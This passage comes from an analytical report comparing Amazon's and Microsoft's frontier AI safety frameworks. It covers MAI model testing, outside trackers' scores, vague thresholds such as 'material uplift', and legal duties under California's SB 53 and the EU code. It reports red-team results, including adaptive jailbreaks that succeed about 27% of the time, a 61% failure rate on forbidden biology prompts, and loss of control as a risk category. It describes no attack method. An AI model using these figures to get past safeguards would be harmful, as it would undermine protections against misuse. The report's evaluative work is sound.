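The clearest case is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from June 2026. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), states that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift were "out of scope for this release". The *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no rating either and refers readers to the technical report for safety information.

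In other safety testing, Microsoft AI's red teams ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting five to ten turns of conversation. Microsoft AI also tried about 9,500 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the model's safeguards. The most sophisticated group of jailbreaks, which adapt to the model's answers, succeeded about 27% of the time, roughly the same as against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. But these tests measure how often the model gives a forbidden answer, not uplift, and the internal red teams did not test tool use, which is central to autonomy.

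Microsoft may not have broken its framework by omitting the dangerous-capability tests. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 34.7 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and it trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that training took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about one fourteenth of Microsoft's old trigger and below the EU's 10^25, although reinforcement learning would add to the total. The model also wasn't obviously beyond the frontier. Human raters slightly preferred it to Sonnet 4.6 (49% to 45%) but preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to it (52% to 43%).

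MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, released on 27 July 2026, is a harder case, because Microsoft built it to find and fix security flaws, and the same skill helps attackers. Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), reports that the company's red team tested for "leading indicators of cyber capability", including writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure and developing complete exploits. An automated system then attacked the model's safeguards, drawing on more than a million jailbreak conversations. Security experts tested the model by hand, and an independent assessor reported no critical-severity findings. That result doesn't replace a rating on the framework's four levels, and Microsoft doesn't mention the framework in the card.

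This testing is more relevant than what MAI-Thinking-1 received, and it is close to the direct screening for cyber capability that Microsoft says it wants to move towards. Microsoft doesn't publish the results of the leading indicator tests, but it reports that the model scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, a benchmark for generating exploits. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the tested version had already gone through safety training and the zeros could partly reflect refusals. Amazon's tests of Nova Premier had the same problem. Microsoft's main protection is to restrict access to customers it has approved.

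On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released seven more models. One of them, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Without a published rating for such a model, outsiders can't tell whether it fell outside the framework, passed the screening without needing a deeper assessment, or received a rating that Microsoft kept private.

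### OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud

The revised framework "governs first party frontier model development", meaning models Microsoft develops itself. An OpenAI model that Microsoft offers unchanged through Azure therefore doesn't need a rating from Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, such a model falls under the company's broader AI governance programme, which uses a central oversight process to check before release that staff have addressed the risks.

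An OpenAI model comes under the framework once fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original model. Where Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it assumes 10^25 FLOP, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This default is fairly strict, because the threshold would be ten times higher if the original had actually taken 10^26 FLOP. Still, few customisations are likely to come close to even the default threshold, so most would stay outside the framework.

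The framework rates individual models, so it fits poorly with products that combine several. Microsoft's security system, MDASH, sends 90% of its tasks to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and the difficult ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*. In Microsoft's tests, the combined system scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a set of more than 1,500 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. Even a low rating for Microsoft's model would not show how dangerous the whole system could be in an attacker's hands.

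## How outside trackers rated the frameworks, and the charge of vagueness

Several outside groups have compared AI companies' published safety frameworks. In the most detailed comparison, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, scored twelve frameworks and gave Amazon and Microsoft 18% each. The researchers' main complaint, which other critics share, is that the companies write too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they have kept their promises.

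### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On each criterion they gave a framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means that the company doesn't mention the matter, and 50% means that it has a structured approach with important gaps. A firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". They then took weighted averages, with a quarter of the total for each of four dimensions:

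| | Amazon | Microsoft | Median | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification: which risks the company looks for, and how they could cause harm | 11% | 7% | 16% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts, and how it would measure it | 16% | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment: safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 23% | 28% | 21% | 41% |
| Risk governance: who decides, and who checks the deciders | 22% | 24% | 20% | 49% |
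| Overall | 18% | 18% | 18% | 34% |

The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon rank sixth and seventh of the twelve, so the median is the average of their two scores.

Amazon has the highest score of all for security measures, 74%, compared with Microsoft's 49%. Amazon's score combines 90% for describing the measures precisely with 50% for evidence that they are strong enough. It earned the 50% for using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. The 90% looks generous, because the criterion requires measures that match each threshold, and Amazon describes a baseline but leaves its more advanced measures undefined. Security measures make up only about 4% of the total score, so Amazon's lead over Microsoft here is worth roughly one point overall.

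Microsoft does better on testing. It scores 75% for matching its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, compared with Amazon's 25%, and 75% for how often it repeats its tests, compared with Amazon's 0%. It also leads on internal audit, 50% to 0%, because it places the framework under its independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure. Microsoft scores 75% for protecting staff who report concerns, and Amazon scores 0%. Amazon leads on sharing information with other companies and governments, 75% to 10%.

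Both companies score poorly on identifying risks, and Microsoft ties for last place. Neither explains why it left out dangers that researchers often discuss, such as large-scale manipulation, and neither describes a process for finding risks nobody has thought of yet. Stelling and colleagues wrongly fault Amazon for omitting nuclear and radiological risks, which its CBRN threshold covers by name.

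Small differences between scores mean little. An appendix to the study gives Microsoft 75% for internal audit instead of 50%, which raises its governance score to 27% and its total to 19%.

The scores are also for Microsoft's original framework. Stelling and colleagues revised their study in March 2026, a month after Microsoft revised its framework, but they credit Microsoft with six-monthly reviews and find "no indication of risk modelling". Both statements are true only of the February 2025 version. The new version would probably gain points for its risk modelling and two extra risk categories, and lose some for repeating the deeper tests less often.

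SaferAI had released an earlier set of ratings in July 2025, also on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The leading companies' scores barely changed in the later set, with Anthropic going from 35% to 34% and OpenAI staying at 33%. SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, are not comparable because SaferAI then also counted research papers and the documentation of individual models.

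### What the other trackers measured

METR compares the twelve frameworks without grading them. It looks for nine common elements and finds all nine in Microsoft's framework and eight in Amazon's, which lacks conditions for halting development. METR also lists Amazon among the companies that address how often they test, though Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% on this. Both judgements are defensible, since Amazon names the stages at which it will test a model but sets no regular interval. METR records only whether an element is present, whereas SaferAI scores how much the company has committed to.

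Neither organisation is a complete outsider. Amazon thanked METR for comments on its draft and later had METR review parts of the Nova evaluations. SaferAI discloses in its study that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third.

AI Lab Watch, a one-person project by Zach Stein-Perlman, judged companies' wider conduct. In July 2025 Stein-Perlman gave Microsoft 3%, the same as xAI and far below Anthropic's 27%. Nearly three quarters of Microsoft's score came from its contribution to safety research. Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment and nothing for preventing misuse, preparing for the most capable attackers or sharing information about risks. Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". The site covered seven companies, but not Amazon. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so the scores predate the MAI models that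 Microsoft released in 2026.

Only one of these trackers was designed to check compliance with the Seoul commitments. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Its highest grade, a B-, went to Anthropic, and six companies received an F. It called all the companies' risk thresholds "vague and non-comprehensive", and named Microsoft and OpenAI specifically.

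The Midas Project's announcement doesn't include grades for Amazon or Microsoft, or a full list of the ten companies that fell short. Six of the sixteen companies had published no real framework, and The Midas Project also names Meta and xAI as failures. If those six all failed, the remaining two failures are among the other eight companies, which include Amazon and Microsoft.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the best-known scorecard. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades eight companies, including Meta, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, but not Amazon or Microsoft. No grade for either company has been found in the next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Amazon has therefore faced much less public grading than the leading laboratories, although it sells their models as well as its own.

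### What would count as a breach

One way to test whether the frameworks are too vague is to look at the key phrases in each promise and ask what an outsider would have to observe to show that the company had broken it.

Amazon's thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyber operations depend on "material uplift". Suppose 2,000 beginners attempt a harmless stand-in for one step in making a weapon. Of the 1,000 who may use the model, 300 succeed, compared with 200 of the 1,000 who may not. The model has clearly helped, but Amazon doesn't say whether a gain of ten percentage points is material. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the result counts towards the threshold.

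Amazon judged that its Nova 2 Lite model's uplift for radiological weapons fell below the CBRN threshold, but it didn't say how large an uplift would have crossed that threshold.

Stelling and colleagues judge such phrases inconsistently. They criticise companies in general for writing "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. Yet they list Amazon's "material uplift" as a relative strength because, in their view, it shows awareness that thresholds should ideally be quantitative. It is hard to see why they credit the phrase with this, since it contains no quantity.

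Another problem is that Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds measure uplift against a baseline that changes over time, so they can loosen even if their wording stays the same. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which METR quotes, avoids this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

In Microsoft's framework, the phrase "meaningful uplift" often determines whether a model is rated medium or high, and so whether Microsoft must reduce the risk before release. On its CBRN scale, a model that gives a little help to someone with a general scientific education fits neither the medium nor the high description.

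Microsoft's scale for autonomy is much easier to test, because it refers to hours and days of human work. An outside laboratory could time programmers on a set of tasks and then give the same tasks to the model. If the model completed several days' work alone, that would contradict a low rating published by Microsoft. But no public rating of a Microsoft model is known, so outsiders can't yet make this comparison.

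The vaguest of the three phrases is Amazon's promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" to a model that crosses a threshold. An outsider could prove a breach if Amazon released such a model with no safeguards, or if a leaked document showed that Amazon thought its safeguards inadequate. Almost any other safeguards would be compatible with the text. If Nova Premier had crossed the threshold, nobody could tell from the framework whether its 61% failure rate on forbidden biology prompts was too high, or whether 10% or 1% would have been.

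This gap is industry-wide. No company in SaferAI's study scores above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues give an example of such a standard, a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. Amazon and Microsoft could write such a rule today, since both already measure how often their safeguards fail.

The comparison with the Seoul text is clearer. AWSInsider (2024), a trade publication about Amazon's cloud business, interpreted the promise "not to develop or deploy" a model with unmanageable risks as requiring companies to "agree to kill development" of it. It printed the clause alongside a statement that Amazon was "proud to endorse" the commitments. Amazon's framework later left out development, however one interprets the word "appropriate".

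Microsoft's promise to pause development comes closer to the Seoul text, but Stelling and colleagues call its trigger for a pause vague and give neither company more than 25% for its policy on halting. Microsoft's low mark is fair as a measure of how easily anyone could hold it to the promise, because Microsoft decides when a risk calls for a pause and outsiders rarely know what a company is training. But the similar marks obscure the fact that only Microsoft promised to pause.

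Outsiders can most easily check the promises about procedure, such as Amazon's promise to publish evaluation information at launch or Microsoft's to publish material revisions within 30 days, because anyone can see whether a document appeared on time. These promises reveal little about how much danger a company will accept, but a breach of one would be much easier to prove than a breach of a threshold.

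### Arguments for flexible wording

Microsoft defends its use of qualitative thresholds in a passage that METR quotes, saying they offer flexibility "at a time of nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess frontier AI.

Amazon's own results support this argument, because they show that a clear numerical cutoff can measure the wrong thing. If Amazon had written in February 2025 that any model above expert level on the Virology Capabilities Test was too dangerous to release, it would have had to hold back Nova Premier, even though its contractor did not find that the model crossed the framework's threshold.

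That is a good reason not to let one benchmark decide a release, but a weaker reason to publish no numbers. Amazon could name a score that triggers further study and, if it releases a model that exceeds that score, publicly explain why.

Another worry is that a company with fixed thresholds could lose out to competitors who go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report this argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Microsoft both work with. The Forum has an obvious interest in making it, but the problem is real. If a cautious company holds back and a careless one releases an equally dangerous model, the public gains little. However, every company could use the same reasoning to loosen its standards because the others might, and vague wording makes this harder to notice.

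xAI's experience shows what precise wording can do. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them. The numbers did not restrain xAI, but they allowed outsiders to see what had happened. If xAI had written "material uplift" instead, Grok 4 could have passed without any visible conflict.

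Companies can also withdraw firmly worded commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had the highest score in SaferAI's study, removed its promise to pause unilaterally. It explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues treat as better practice than making a change without explanation.

They also acknowledge the limits of their scores. They assess what a company wrote, which may be better or worse than what it does. They check whether a company describes a process, but cannot tell whether the process is any good. Choosing between a score of 25% and 50% is partly a matter of judgement. They also measure a young field against an aspirational standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

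The first of these limits matters most for Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon has published two detailed evaluations under its framework, with outside assessors and some unflattering results, while Microsoft is not known to have published a rating under its own. The equal scores of 18% don't reflect this difference in practice, and Stelling and colleagues didn't intend them to.

The high standard only partly explains the low scores. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times what Amazon and Microsoft got. On governance it would score 75%, because companies can borrow audits, risk committees and reporting lines from other industries. Amazon could therefore commit to an internal audit, as Microsoft has, without waiting for scientific progress. On risk analysis the same company would score only 28%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked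 out how to write good thresholds. Microsoft's argument that the science is immature is therefore strongest for thresholds, where Microsoft uses it, and does little to justify vagueness elsewhere.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for companies' own learning than for helping outsiders hold the companies accountable. That might be acceptable for voluntary documents, but governments have begun to base legal duties on them.

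### When the wording becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, as METR quotes it. They must describe how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

The law fines a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This gives companies an incentive to write vaguely, because precise promises carry more legal risk. The state could easily show that a company had broken a promise to keep successful jailbreaks below 1%, but it would struggle to show that safeguards were not "appropriate". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises may create liability, but reply that this is part of accountability. The fine is a small deterrent, though. Even for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties, with revenue just above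 $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Both companies are far above that revenue, so the duties apply to them if they train models using more than 10^26 operations, the law's threshold. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 appears to be well below that threshold, but Microsoft revised its framework partly with the law in mind and may be preparing for larger models.

It is unclear whether Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter model, Ergo, passed 10^26 training operations, and its size alone doesn't settle the question. By the usual estimate, a model of that size would pass 10^26 after about 15 trillion tokens if it used all its parameters for every token. If it used only a few per cent of them at a time, as MAI-Thinking-1 does, it would need hundreds of trillions of tokens.

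If the law does cover Amazon, the company would need to add to its February 2025 framework or publish a separate document. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer must also describe how it manages risk when it uses a model internally, but Amazon's central promise concerns public deployment.

The EU's rules cover smaller models, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. According to METR, the EU's code of practice requires signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be "measurable" and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

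Amazon's and Microsoft's original thresholds meet the first of these conditions, and a model rated below the top tier would meet the last. Measurability is harder to achieve. Microsoft's autonomy scale comes fairly close, but "material uplift" and "meaningful uplift" need further definition before anyone could measure them. A company could give that definition to the AI Office without publishing it, so regulators may learn more than the public.

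Microsoft has set no thresholds for two categories, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If it identifies them as systemic risks of a model under the code, it will have to define measurable tiers for both.
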